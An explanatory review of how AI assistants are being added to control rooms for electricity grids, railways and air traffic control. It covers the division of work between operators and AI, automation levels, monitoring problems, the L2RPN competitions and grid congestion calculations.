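# Human-AI co-learning and augmented cognition in the operation of electricity grids, railways and air traffic control

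## What control-room operators decide, and why AI is being added

Electricity grids, railways and airspace are networks that people run from control rooms. Staff watch the network on screens, use forecasts to look ahead, and step in when part of it is about to exceed its limits, for example when a power line would carry too much current or a block of airspace would hold more aircraft than one controller can follow. Here, "operator" means whoever in the control room is responsible for such a decision, whether a grid operator, a train dispatcher, an air traffic controller or a controllers' supervisor.

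Software has long helped operators with monitoring and simulation, but operators have mostly chosen the actions themselves. Network companies and researchers are now adding AI assistants. These are programs, usually built with machine learning, that inform the operator, recommend actions or carry them out. TenneT, a high-voltage grid company, already uses a tool called GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of such a company. The US Federal Aviation Administration is extending its AI-assisted SMART tool to all 22 en route centres, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026).

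### An overloaded line on the grid

A power line heats up as it carries more current, so its temperature rating limits how much it may carry. If the current stays too high for too long, the metal expands and protective equipment disconnects the line. Its load then moves to neighbouring lines, which may also overload, and a chain of disconnections can cause a blackout. Engineers call the overload "congestion", and relieving it is everyday work for grid operators.

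The operator starts from measurements of power flows and the positions of the breakers, the switches that determine which lines connect to which. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, also lists forecasts of generation and demand, the maintenance schedule and signals from the electricity market. The operator has to know which remedial actions are available at that moment to relieve or prevent an overload, since some switches need a pause between uses. One remedial action is a topology action, which changes how lines connect at a substation so that power takes another path. Another is redispatch, which means ordering some generators to produce more and others less. The operator can also draw on batteries, cut back wind and solar output, or limit consumption by a few percent. Topology actions are attractive because they avoid the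 cost of redispatch.

Operators choose among these options without a ranked list. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, a 2020 paper by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE, describes engineers who think of a candidate from experience, try it in a simulation tool, read the result and try another. Their forecasts cover the next few hours in five-minute steps. Depending on the case, they need cooperation from other control centres, field crews, market participants or the operators of a neighbouring country's grid, and operational rules set in advance who leads.

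Operators must also deal with overloads that have not happened yet. The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts and have a limit of 100 each. Both are within their limits, but if one fails and its whole flow moves to the other, the remaining line will carry 120, so the present state breaks the rule. Planners write N-k for the loss of k elements at once, and k is usually 1.

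*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) softens this by applying the test to the state of the grid after both a failure from a prescribed list and the operator's remedial actions. In the example, the operator need not cut the flows beforehand if a switching action could bring the surviving line back under 100 megawatts quickly enough.

The last time to decide is the time by which an action must take effect, minus the time it needs to do so. Marot and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which an operator begins monitoring at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible incident in one area around 8:30, which only one preventive action could address, and another in a second area around 9:00, for which three actions exist. The clock times below are from their example, but the lead times are invented to illustrate the calculation.

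| Action | Effect needed by | Lead time | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive action, first area | 8:30 | 85 minutes | 7:05 |
| Switching lines, second area | 9:00 | 10 minutes | 8:50 |
| Starting a generator, second area | 9:00 | 90 minutes | 7:30 |

The later incident is in one sense easier, because the operator can wait. In the case Marot and colleagues describe, a new simulation at 8:00 shows that the problem in the second area has disappeared. An operator who had relied on the generator would have had to order it half an hour before learning that it was not needed. In the first area, the operator must decide five minutes into the shift whether to act on a forecast that may be wrong or give up the only remedy. An action in one area can also change the flows in the other.

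### A late train

Suppose a long-distance train has left a station eight minutes late and will reach a junction at the same time as a freight train. The dispatcher sees the positions of the trains in one region, the state of the tracks and any deviations from the timetable. The dispatcher can change a train's speed, change the order in which trains pass a point, reroute a train or give it another platform. Holding the freight train spares the long-distance train further delay, but may leave the freight train standing where a regional train needs to pass ten minutes later.

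The task is hard because consequences spread in this way. In its full form it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method guarantees the best answer in reasonable time as the network grows. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) run more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and that the German network carries over 40,000 train journeys a day. SBB's dispatchers have software that follows traffic in real time and offers routing options, but experienced staff still do most of the dispatching manually.

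Dispatchers coordinate their decisions with the people who run the infrastructure, the trains and the maintenance work, and sometimes with operators of other modes of transport. They have minutes to decide after an accident or a technical failure, but may have up to a few hours when there is a temporary obstruction or a shift in demand.

A poor rescheduling decision delays trains but should not cause a collision, because a separate signalling system keeps trains apart whatever the dispatcher or an AI assistant proposes. Electricity grids have automatic protection too, but when it disconnects a line to save equipment, it can worsen conditions on the rest of the grid.

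### A crowded sector

Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors, each managed by a team of controllers. When a sector has more traffic than its team can handle, a supervisor can split it horizontally, vertically or both, and give the new part to another team. When traffic falls, the supervisor merges sectors again, which frees staff. This splitting and merging is called sectorisation.

The supervisor weighs expected traffic, weather, equipment, military use of the airspace and, above all, who is on duty. According to Mussi and colleagues, this information is spread across several platforms, and no integrated tool helps to combine it. Airlines, airports, technical teams, national air forces and EUROCONTROL's network manager may all contribute to the decision, although one person usually makes the final choice. The supervisor can prepare a new layout an hour or two ahead if the cause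 is foreseeable, such as a planned military exercise, but has only minutes if a controller falls ill.

The minimum distances between aircraft set a geometric limit on how many a sector can hold, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify the controllers' ability to monitor the airspace as the main constraint. Extra capacity therefore depends on training and certifying more controllers or reducing each controller's workload.

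### What the three decisions share

The comparison between these domains comes largely from a workshop at which Mussi and colleagues analysed scenarios with two grid companies, two railways and the Portuguese air navigation provider. They found that decisions in the three domains have much the same structure. Each network has a capacity that events can suddenly reduce. Operators rely on forecasts of weather, demand and human behaviour, any of which may be wrong. Several people share each decision, from planners working months ahead to staff acting within minutes.

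The aims also conflict. A grid operator may have to accept a smaller safety margin to keep wind power flowing. A rail dispatcher delays one train to keep another on time, and an air traffic supervisor who admits more aircraft adds to a controller's workload. Operators have no formula for these trade-offs, which is one reason their judgement is hard to replace.

Operators also have a very large number of possible actions to choose from. If a dispatcher had only two choices for each of 20 trains, there would be 1,048,576 combinations. One simulated test grid has more than 65,000 separate switching actions, plus about 200 settings that vary continuously. People cope by considering the few options that experience brings to mind, so they may well miss a better one.

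Leyli-abadi and colleagues found railways and air traffic the most similar pair. A plausible reason is that both move vehicles, which can wait, whereas power redistributes across the grid as soon as a line disconnects. The air traffic supervisor's decision is still unusual, because splitting a sector reassigns controllers without moving aircraft. The staff on duty are therefore part of the network's capacity. The general design of an AI assistant that works well for a grid operator may carry over to railways and air traffic, but the assistant may still need different information, safeguards and measures of success.

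### Why the strain is growing

Wind and solar output changes with the weather, which makes flows on the grid harder to predict, while ageing equipment and slow construction push operators closer to the limits. Control rooms have responded over the years by adding applications and screens. Marot and colleagues describe operators who work with dozens of screens and must mentally connect alarms from separate programs. They judge that this was manageable with up to about ten applications but no longer is.

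Operators' own accounts are scarcer. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) is based on a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic grid operators. They reported more active work to balance production and consumption. They saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, the skills it would demand, and stress. Earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant.

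Svensson's thesis *Being in Control* (2025) appears to report the same survey, with results in percentages that are converted to head counts here. All 15 respondents expected highly automated support tools to become more common, 12 expected them to make their tasks more efficient, and 9 were optimistic about their introduction. Four were satisfied with their current tools and 9 were dissatisfied. One respondent complained that many alarms arrive with the same priority. Another pointed to the Nordic market's move from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, which leaves a quarter of the time for each round of work, and concluded that "everything needs to be automated". A third wrote that "more automation often means more things can go wrong".

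Fifteen people from one region cannot represent the profession. The questionnaire went out through a contact person at each company, and not every contact replied. Nobody knows how many operators received it, so the response rate is unknown. The answers are indicative at best, but they suggest that operators can want automation and still distrust the particular tools their employers install, and both attitudes seem reasonable.

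The change is simpler for railways and air traffic control, where traffic is growing. SBB plans to raise its capacity by 30% by 2040, on a network that is already among the densest in the world. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a projection that air traffic will grow by 2% a year, which compounds to about 22% in a decade.

The main argument for using AI rather than conventional programs is speed. Conventional programs can calculate a good remedy for congestion from the physics of the grid, but Mussi and colleagues note in their 2024 position paper that this may take too long when there are many combinations of switching and redispatch to examine. A machine-learning system does most of its computing beforehand, during training, and can then propose an action almost at once, which leaves the operator time to check the proposal with slower, more reliable tools.

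This argument is sound, but it does not establish that operators decide better with such an assistant than without one. Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely too heavily on the system and lose the expertise they need when it fails. An assistant can also add to the monitoring it was meant to reduce.

### Augmented cognition and co-learning

Researchers hope AI will give operators more than faster recommendations. One goal is augmented cognition, which broadly means technology that extends a person's perception, memory or reasoning, such as a display that picks out the three power lines most likely to overload. In a narrower sense, the term means technology that measures a person's mental state and adapts to it. For example, Mussi and colleagues propose, as a line of research, that an assistant could estimate stress from physiological signals and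 simplify what it shows.

In co-learning, the operator and the AI each change what they know or do because of their work with the other. Suppose an assistant proposes sector layouts, and a supervisor keeps moving one of the boundaries. If the assistant's later proposals take account of those corrections, the AI has learned. If the supervisor discovers that the proposals tend to go wrong in thunderstorms, and checks them more closely on such days, the supervisor has learned too. Co-learning requires both, so it does not include a program that only retrains on operators' logged decisions, or an operator who gets used to a program that never changes. According to Mussi and colleagues, there are still few real examples of co-learning systems.

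In this example, the supervisor gains a better mental model, which is a working idea of how a system behaves. Operators have mental models of the network, the AI, their colleagues and their own habits. They use these models for situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

### The project behind the joint approach

Grid engineers, railway researchers and air traffic specialists used to study these topics mostly separately. Much of the work that combines them comes from AI4REALNET, a European Union research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of just under €4 million. Ricardo Bessa of the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC coordinates the project and reports its dates and budget in *AINETUS*. The industrial partners are RTE and TenneT for electricity, Deutsche Bahn and SBB for railways, and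 NAV Portugal for air traffic. Universities and research institutes from several countries contribute the computer science, psychology and philosophy.

CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, the EU's official description of the project, names augmented cognition and co-learning among its goals. The work covers three interaction modes, from AI-assisted human control through joint decision-making to AI control under human supervision. The partners chose six use cases, two for each domain:

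- an assistant that warns grid operators of congestion and recommends remedies;
- the transfer of such an assistant from simulation to a real grid, where data are noisy or missing and the operator may have to fill the gaps;
- automatic train rescheduling under a human supervisor;
- an assistant that recommends options to a dispatcher who does the rescheduling;
- an assistant for splitting and merging airspace sectors;
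- an assistant that plans sectors and traffic flows around temporary military airspace.

Researchers cannot let an untrained AI experiment on a live network, so the project relies on three open-source simulators. RTE developed Grid2Op, in which a program controls a virtual power grid and has to deal with overloads and equipment failures. One of its larger test grids has 118 substations and 186 lines, far fewer than the French network has. Flatland, which Deutsche Bahn and SBB helped to build, represents a railway as a grid of cells with tracks running through them. Each train makes one move per fixed time step, and random breakdowns block the line. BlueSky, which Delft University of Technology began in 2013, simulates air traffic with models of aircraft performance and a worldwide navigation database. Researchers can use all three to train AI and to compare their methods on common tests.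 Success in them is evidence that a method works on a simplified network, and Flatland's is very simplified.

The literature relies on one consortium, whose members wrote the main comparisons of the three domains, supplied the scenarios behind them, and developed or helped to develop the simulators. Their access to working control rooms lets them describe these decisions in detail that few outsiders could match. But they were funded to treat the three networks together, which gives them good reason to find the networks alike, and independent studies such as the Nordic survey are still few and small.

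## Dividing the work between operator and AI

Anyone who adds AI to a control room must first settle which parts of a decision it takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

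The scale for decision-making has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At the next levels it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. In the middle of the scale it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one level above that it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At higher levels it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it acts without involving the person at all. A system can score high on one stage and low on another, as with a weather radar, which gathers information automatically but makes no decisions.

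Leyli-abadi and colleagues define three interaction modes for grids, railways and air traffic, each a combination of such grades. In AI-assisted human control, the AI gathers and analyses much of the information and may also propose a decision, but only the operator acts. In joint decision-making, operator and AI can each observe, decide and act independently, so each must keep track of what the other is doing. In AI control under human supervision, the AI carries out whole functions that are simple enough to understand from the outside, and the operator combines them to complete a task. If something breaks, the operator must be able to return to finer control, down to single actions. In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, has a parallel classification of AI levels, which matters mainly for certification.

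The label "human control" can overstate how much control the operator has. AI-assisted human control allows the AI to select the action, and an operator who has two minutes and a single suggestion has mainly nominal control.

### One overload in three modes

Mussi and colleagues show a sample screen from a prototype assistant for grid operators. One alert reports an overload of 112% on line 7, presumably meaning 112% of the line's limit, and another warns of an N-1 risk on line 12. The assistant recommends two remedies, a switching action at substation 5 and a cut of 3 megawatts at generator 2. The table shows how the steps in this case could be divided in each of the three modes. The alerts and remedies come from the prototype, but the division of steps is an illustration based on the definitions above.

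| Step | AI-assisted human control | Joint decision-making | AI control under human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | AI raises the alerts, operator reads them | Both watch the grid, and either may spot the overload first | AI detects the overload |
| Analyse | AI works out remedies, operator tests them in a simulator | Operator studies line 7 while AI studies line 12 | AI compares remedies against goals the operator set earlier |
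| Decide | Operator chooses a remedy, possibly one the AI did not list | Each decides on its own part, and the operator can change the AI's proposals | AI chooses the switching action |
| Act | Operator orders the switching | Each acts on its own part and informs the other | AI switches |
| Follow up | Operator confirms that line 7 is within its limit | Both check the combined effect | Operator reviews the result, adjusts the goals or takes back control |

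Joint decision-making creates a kind of error that the other modes largely avoid. Suppose the operator orders the switching at substation 5 while the AI, unaware of this, cuts generator 2. Either remedy alone might have been enough, but both together waste money and may push the flow onto another line that neither was monitoring. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that co-learning may require less automation at the acting stage, with the AI giving specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify.

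Designs for railways and air traffic control span the same range. In the most automated railway design that Mussi and colleagues describe, the AI reschedules trains by itself, and supervisors adjust its priorities and the delay at which it steps in. For airspace sectors, the AI can make recommendations or act once the supervisor approves, which is called "management by consent". Under full automation, the supervisor can only revise a layout after it has taken effect.

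### What the choice depends on

Leyli-abadi and colleagues hold that no single division of work suits every network or every situation. The time available rules out some divisions. Suppose a decision is due by 9:10, and an operator needs three minutes to understand an alert and five to test the proposed remedy. If the alert arrives at 9:00, the operator finishes with two minutes to spare. If it arrives at 9:05, the operator would finish three minutes late, and so must either approve the remedy without fully checking it or miss the deadline. The designer then has to make the system raise the alert sooner, let operators approve certain actions in advance, or let the AI act on its own.

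If an AI is equally good at both tasks, the case for autonomy is stronger in train rescheduling than in grid switching. Railway signalling limits the harm from a bad rescheduling decision, whereas a bad switching action on a heavily loaded grid can set off further disconnections.

The division of work also depends on how well the AI has been tested. TenneT's GridOptions offers only AI-assisted human control, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want to keep it that way until the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They note that measures of its uncertainty and robustness are still missing. This caution is sensible, because operators who have used a tool for a year in an advisory role have seen some of its mistakes while the consequences were still small.

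An operator's approval is useful only if the operator can tell good proposals from bad ones. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) doubt that operators can do this. They argue that an AI's remaining mistakes become harder to spot as it improves, and that people cannot supervise a system that processes more data than they could, with a model they do not understand. They conclude that people are not suited to evaluating AI recommendations and bearing responsibility for them.

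They argue this without measurements, and the claim seems too strong for the grid. An operator can test a proposed switching action in a physics-based power-flow simulator and see whether line 7 drops below its limit, without knowing how the AI found the action. It is much harder to check whether the AI overlooked a better remedy, or whether the forecast used in both the proposal and the simulation is wrong. An air traffic supervisor is probably in a weaker position than the grid operator, because no calculation can predict as reliably how a particular team will cope with a new sector layout.

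### Whether the remaining tasks make a job

A division of work can pass all these tests and still leave the operator with only leftover tasks. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) adapts ten criteria from the psychology of work and describes what high, medium and low ratings mean for each. The criteria include whether the job is a whole and identifiable piece of work, whether it affects other people, how much freedom it allows and whether the person learns how well they did. A job rates high on freedom to decide if the operator can carry out their own ideas and fully override the AI, medium if they pick from a limited set of AI options, and low if they have to follow the AI's choice.

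Hamouche and colleagues say that the ratings still need testing against real work, but testing will not remove a conflict in one of them. A job rates high on problem solving only if the AI provides no solutions, which would count against any assistant that recommends remedies, even a good one. The criteria are useful for listing what a design takes away from the operator, but a total score would mean little.

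Zinsli and colleagues build such criteria into a three-step method. A team first observes and interviews experienced staff to record how they actually do each part of the task. It then sketches possible AI functions for each part and rates the role left to the person, including whether they would still use and renew the knowledge the job requires. The team repeats this until the role is acceptable, and only then designs the screen, on the grounds that a good interface cannot fix a role that nobody can perform.

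The worked example is an invented heating and ventilation company that wants help preparing quotations. If an AI analyses the project data and writes the requirements, the planners lose the background they need to judge the result. The final design therefore has the planners do the analysis without AI. The AI instead lists evidence for and against the systems they propose. This protects their expertise, but the company wanted AI because its staff could not get through all the old project data. A grid company would face the same trade-off if it kept AI out of the analysis that overwhelms its operators.

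### Mapping a task with the Joint Control Framework

A design should specify what the operator decides, because that could be a goal, a plan or the position of one switch. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated...* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) presents the Joint Control Framework, which distinguishes six levels at which a person or a machine can exercise control. The examples in the table apply these levels to the overload on line 7.

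| Level | What it concerns | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Routine congestion, or the start of a storm emergency |
| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Keep every line within its limit |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs and priorities | Cost of redispatch against a smaller safety margin |
| 3. Generic | Type of plan | Relieve the line by switching |
| 2. Implementations | Resources and timing | Which breakers at substation 5, and when |
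| 1. Physical | State of individual objects | Current on line 7, position of a breaker |

The top two levels concern why something happens, the middle two what happens, and the bottom two how it happens. A control belongs to the level of the thing it changes. In one of Lundberg and Johansson's examples, a lever that sets the speed of a moving object is at level 1, but a lever that tells the automation how to balance competing goals is at level 4.

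An analyst first lists the processes under way and who controls each. On the sample grid, these processes are the overload on line 7 and the N-1 risk on line 12. The analyst then notes the levels at which the AI can work and those at which the operator can see or change something. Finally, the analyst draws a timeline, called the Score, that marks when the operator receives information, decides and acts, and at which level. For line 7, it might show an alert about the current at 9:00 (level 1), a proposed switching plan at 9:02 (level 3), the operator's choice between cost and safety margin at 9:05 (level 4) and the order to the breakers at 9:06 (level 2).

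Drawing the work this way exposes some problems before anyone writes software. If line 12 also needs a decision at 9:05, the operator has two decisions to make at once. If the AI plans at level 3 but hands over only raw currents when it fails, the operator has to rebuild the plan from level 1 under time pressure. The Score can also show that the person is no longer in control. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a cockpit warning to pull up, which leaves the pilot no real alternative. An operator who can only press "approve" is in a similar position.

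The framework describes how work is divided but does not rank one division against another. Lundberg and Johansson discuss it using an episode from an air traffic control tower simulator and a procedure from a design for managing drone traffic, so its value for grid and railway control rooms has to be inferred by analogy.

### The trouble with monitoring

A common compromise is to let the machine do the work while a person watches. Bainbridge (1983) described the problems with this in *Ironies of automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they cannot think how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator has to monitor the automation and, when it fails, call for help or take over. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the understanding to diagnose the fault, but an operator gets little practice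 in either while the automation runs well. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the first irony, that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution.

Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Mussi and colleagues note that passive supervisors quickly become less vigilant and more tired. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) adds that turning active controllers into passive monitors is especially problematic when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

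Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force known for her work on situation awareness, extended the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). One of her five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, now looks outdated, but the others do not depend on it. A more capable and adaptive AI is harder to understand, its limits and biases are harder to see, and people become worse at compensating for its shortcomings. Fluent communication makes it even harder to judge how far to trust the AI. If she is right, better AI will make the human monitor's job harder, as Zinsli and colleagues also argue.

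The best-known quantitative evidence comes from an older study, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if it covered later stages of the four described above or did more within a stage. More automation improved performance in routine operation and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also worsened situation awareness and people's performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

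By that finding, a display that highlights the lines most likely to overload is on the safer side of the boundary, and an assistant that recommends one switching action is on the riskier side. GridOptions, which presents several plans with their advantages and drawbacks, is near the boundary. The finding rests on only eighteen experiments, all of which predate the present generation of AI assistants. It is a weak reason to rule out tools that recommend actions, though a good reason to test them, including in cases where they fail.

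### The operator as director

To address the monitoring problem, Mussi and colleagues propose a more active role for the operator, as a "director" who instructs one or more AI agents. The agents divide the work among themselves or pass it down a hierarchy. The operator might set an aim such as "reduce the load in Region A by 20%", and the agents would work out which local generators to start and how to reroute the power. The operator works mainly at levels 4 to 6 of the framework and the agents at levels 1 to 3.

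The proposal deals well with boredom, since a director has decisions to make even when nothing is wrong. It is less clear that it meets Bainbridge's objection, because when an agent fails, someone still has to choose the breakers at substation 5, and a person who has spent months setting regional goals may be poorly prepared to do it. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg address this handover with a design concept in which human and automation work in parallel at different levels, such as goals and plans. When the automation can no longer manage alone, it consults the person instead of handing over the controls.

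Mussi and colleagues argue that the director role supports human autonomy and situation awareness, but they report no test of it. In May 2026, CORDIS's list of outputs from the AI4REALNET project, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, included a user evaluation of a decision-support tool for grid congestion. No title on the list suggested a trial of the director role, so its benefits remain plausible but unsupported by published results.

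### Where approval is too slow

If people are poor at passively monitoring AI, one remedy is to give them more to do, and another is to stop requiring their approval. Mussi and colleagues accept that full autonomy may be desirable for certain tasks. Hamouche and colleagues cite research by Vaccaro and others (2024) showing that people and AI deciding together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Where the AI is better, a human check may make decisions worse.

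Whether it is worth letting an AI act alone also depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. Suppose that acting alone brings one unit of benefit each time the AI works and does 99 units of harm each time it fails. The benefit and harm are then equal at a failure rate of 1%. In train rescheduling, the harm may be small enough to make autonomy attractive fairly soon. On the grid, a failure could cause a blackout, so the acceptable failure rate is far lower, and showing that an AI meets it takes much more testing.

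Some events leave no time for approval. On 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. These entries come from a timeline published that year by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid companies.

| Local time in Spain | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:03 and from 12:19 | Two periods of oscillation, each lasting a few minutes; operators act to dampen them |
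| 12:32:57 | A series of generation losses begins in southern Spain |
| 12:33:18 to 12:33:21 | Frequency falls to 48.0 hertz, against a normal 50; automatic systems disconnect consumers |
| 12:33:21 | Protective equipment disconnects the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system has collapsed |

Operators had minutes to respond to the oscillations, and did so. But the collapse came 27 seconds after the first loss of generation in the series, which is less time than a person needs to read an alert, test a remedy and approve it. Only automatic equipment could act that quickly, and people controlled it through settings they had chosen long before. There is no indication that AI contributed to the blackout, and the timeline gives no reason to think AI would have prevented it. At this speed, AI would be an alternative to fixed protection rules, which are simpler to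 test than a learned policy.

Most of the decisions that AI assistants address take minutes or hours, and how much autonomy AI should have in those decisions is still debated. The US National Academies scheduled a workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 and 27 October 2026. Its draft agenda included a session on the critical roles of humans in operations, followed by group discussions of whether autonomous grid operation by AI agents is realistic.

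## Building the AI that finds and ranks actions

In all three interaction modes, the AI must find actions that work and rank them. Designers usually start by formulating the operator's task as a sequential decision problem, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation in which the next is made.

### Operation as a decision problem

The standard form is the Markov decision process, which has four main parts. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) applies it to the grid, and the table extends the four parts to railways and airspace.

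| Part | Grid | Railway | Airspace sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: what the AI observes now | Power flows, connections, generation, demand | Train positions, delays, blocked tracks | Expected traffic, present sectors, staff on duty |
| Action: what it can change | Switching, redispatch | Holding, rerouting or reordering trains | Splitting or merging sectors |
| Transition: what may happen next | Power redistributes, wind changes, a line fails | Trains move, one breaks down | Traffic arrives, a controller falls ill |
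| Cost: what it should avoid | Overloads, redispatch costs, blackouts | Delay | Overloaded controllers, extra teams |

Researchers often use a reward instead of a cost, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. A good policy earns a high total reward over the whole period, so the value V of a state s depends on everything that can follow from it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ]

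Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour away counts about 89% as much as an immediate one. Later rewards matter because a switching action that relieves a line now can leave the substation unavailable a few minutes later, when another line needs it more.

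The formula would determine every decision if anyone could compute V, but there are too many actions to try. In the simulated grids, each element of a substation (a line, generator or consumer) connects to one of two busbars, the metal bars that join equipment together. A substation with n elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 alternatives to its present arrangement, since swapping the two busbars changes nothing (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026, *MARL2GRID-TR*). A substation with seven elements therefore has 63 alternatives, and one with 17 has 65,535.

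If simulating one action takes 10 milliseconds, trying all 65,535 would take about 11 minutes, by which time the simulated grid has moved on by two steps. Trying every sequence of two actions would take more than a year. Faster computers offer limited help because the full problem is NP-hard.

### Ways to narrow the search

Optimisation with simulation is closest to what operators already do. A solver or a list of known remedies supplies candidates, a physics simulation predicts what each would do, and the program ranks them by the predicted result. The program needs no training, and an engineer can trace a choice back to a calculation. But much of the computing happens while the operator waits, so the program can only look a short way ahead.

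Reinforcement learning moves the computing into training. An agent, a program that observes and acts, repeatedly tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its policy towards those that earned a reward. In principle it can learn that an action brings a benefit hours later. But it has to find good actions by chance before it can learn from them, which rarely happens when there are 65,000 possible actions.

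An agent can avoid some of this trial and error by imitating a teacher, which can be a slower solver or human operators. It learns from many example states to predict the teacher's choices. This gives it a good start, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes.

Designers can also divide the problem among several agents. In a hierarchy, one agent makes the broad decision and another works out the details. In a distributed design, each agent manages one region, much as network companies divide their own territory. Each agent then has fewer actions to learn about. However, power flows across regional borders, so a remedy in one region can overload a line in the next.

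### The L2RPN competitions

Most evidence on how these methods compare for the grid comes from *Learning to Run a Power Network* (L2RPN), a competition series that RTE started in 2019. Entrants submit a program to keep a simulated grid running. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the first edition used a 14-node grid and allowed only topology actions. Later editions added larger grids, redispatch, batteries and an opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

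Every winner up to 2023 had a learned component. Only one, a joint winner in 2019, acted on its learned policy without first testing actions in the simulator. The 2022 winner combined a neural network with a search through possible futures, restricted to 2,000 switching actions. The 2023 winner used a learned agent for switching and a conventional optimiser for the generators.

Simple search often did nearly as well. In 2021, the second-place entry simulated 208 actions and took the one that left the lowest peak loading. In 2022, the second-place team tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on brute-force search, and the third-place entry used no learning. These results suggest that learning is useful for choosing which actions to simulate but much less dependable as a replacement for simulation.

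The 2026 edition is named after the AI4REALNET project and uses the 118-substation grid, in week-long scenarios of five-minute steps. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that has no learned decision rule. On the final test, the entry kept the grid running to the end in 189 of 208 scenarios and scored 64.39. The paper reports that it was among the top five entries on the evaluation leaderboard but does not give the final ranking.

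Operating cost makes up 80% of the score and the use of available renewable energy 20%. Each part runs from −100 to 100, so the score is not a percentage of success. In an earlier phase, the same controller completed fewer scenarios (184 of 208) but scored higher (72.93), and its designers have not yet found out why.

### Screening for outages

A full simulation of every possible failure takes time, so programs often begin with a cheaper estimate. If a line fails, a roughly fixed share of its flow moves to each of the other lines. Engineers can calculate these shares in advance from the layout of the grid. They call them line outage distribution factors, and the estimate takes one multiplication and one addition:

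flow after the outage = flow before + factor × flow on the failed line

Suppose line A carries 60 megawatts and has a limit of 90. Line B carries 100 megawatts, and 0.4 of its flow moves to A if B fails. Line A would then carry 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 megawatts, 10 more than its limit. The N-1 rule requires a remedy even though no line is overloaded yet.

Suppose also that each megawatt of redispatch lowers the flow on A by 0.3 megawatts and the flow on B by 0.1. Lowering the flow on B also helps, because B then has less to pass to A in the outage. Each redispatched megawatt therefore lowers A's flow after the outage by 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 megawatts. Removing the excess of 10 megawatts takes 10 ÷ 0.34, or about 29.4 megawatts of redispatch. Someone who overlooked the effect on B would order 33.3 megawatts and pay for almost 4 too many.

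On a grid with 186 lines, a program can check how losing each line would affect every other line with 186 × 185 = 34,410 such sums. The estimate ignores voltage changes and power losses, and it fails if losing the line would split the grid in two. It is good for deciding what to simulate, but a program should not act on it alone.

### A controller without a learned decision rule

The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues built starts each five-minute cycle by checking the most heavily loaded line. As long as no line exceeds 90% of its limit, the controller mostly does routine cleanup, such as lifting restrictions on wind and solar output. Above 90%, it may try some preventive redispatch. It usually begins a wide search only when it forecasts a line at 130% or more within ten minutes.

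The search draws on a library of 907 substation arrangements that relieved overloads in earlier simulations, plus some simple arrangements near the trouble. It also includes disconnecting a line on purpose, which redistributes power in the same way as a line failure. The controller can therefore use the outage factors to screen the lines, and it keeps at most three candidates.

A separate program sets the generators, batteries and renewable output together. This problem is convex, which roughly means that a solver making small improvements won't get stuck before it reaches the best answer. The program puts the heaviest penalty on overloads, a lighter one on cutting renewable output, and very small ones on redispatch and storage. It also limits how fast each generator's output can change to what that generator can manage. For outages scheduled in the next four hours, it adds the kind of limit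 worked out above for lines A and B.

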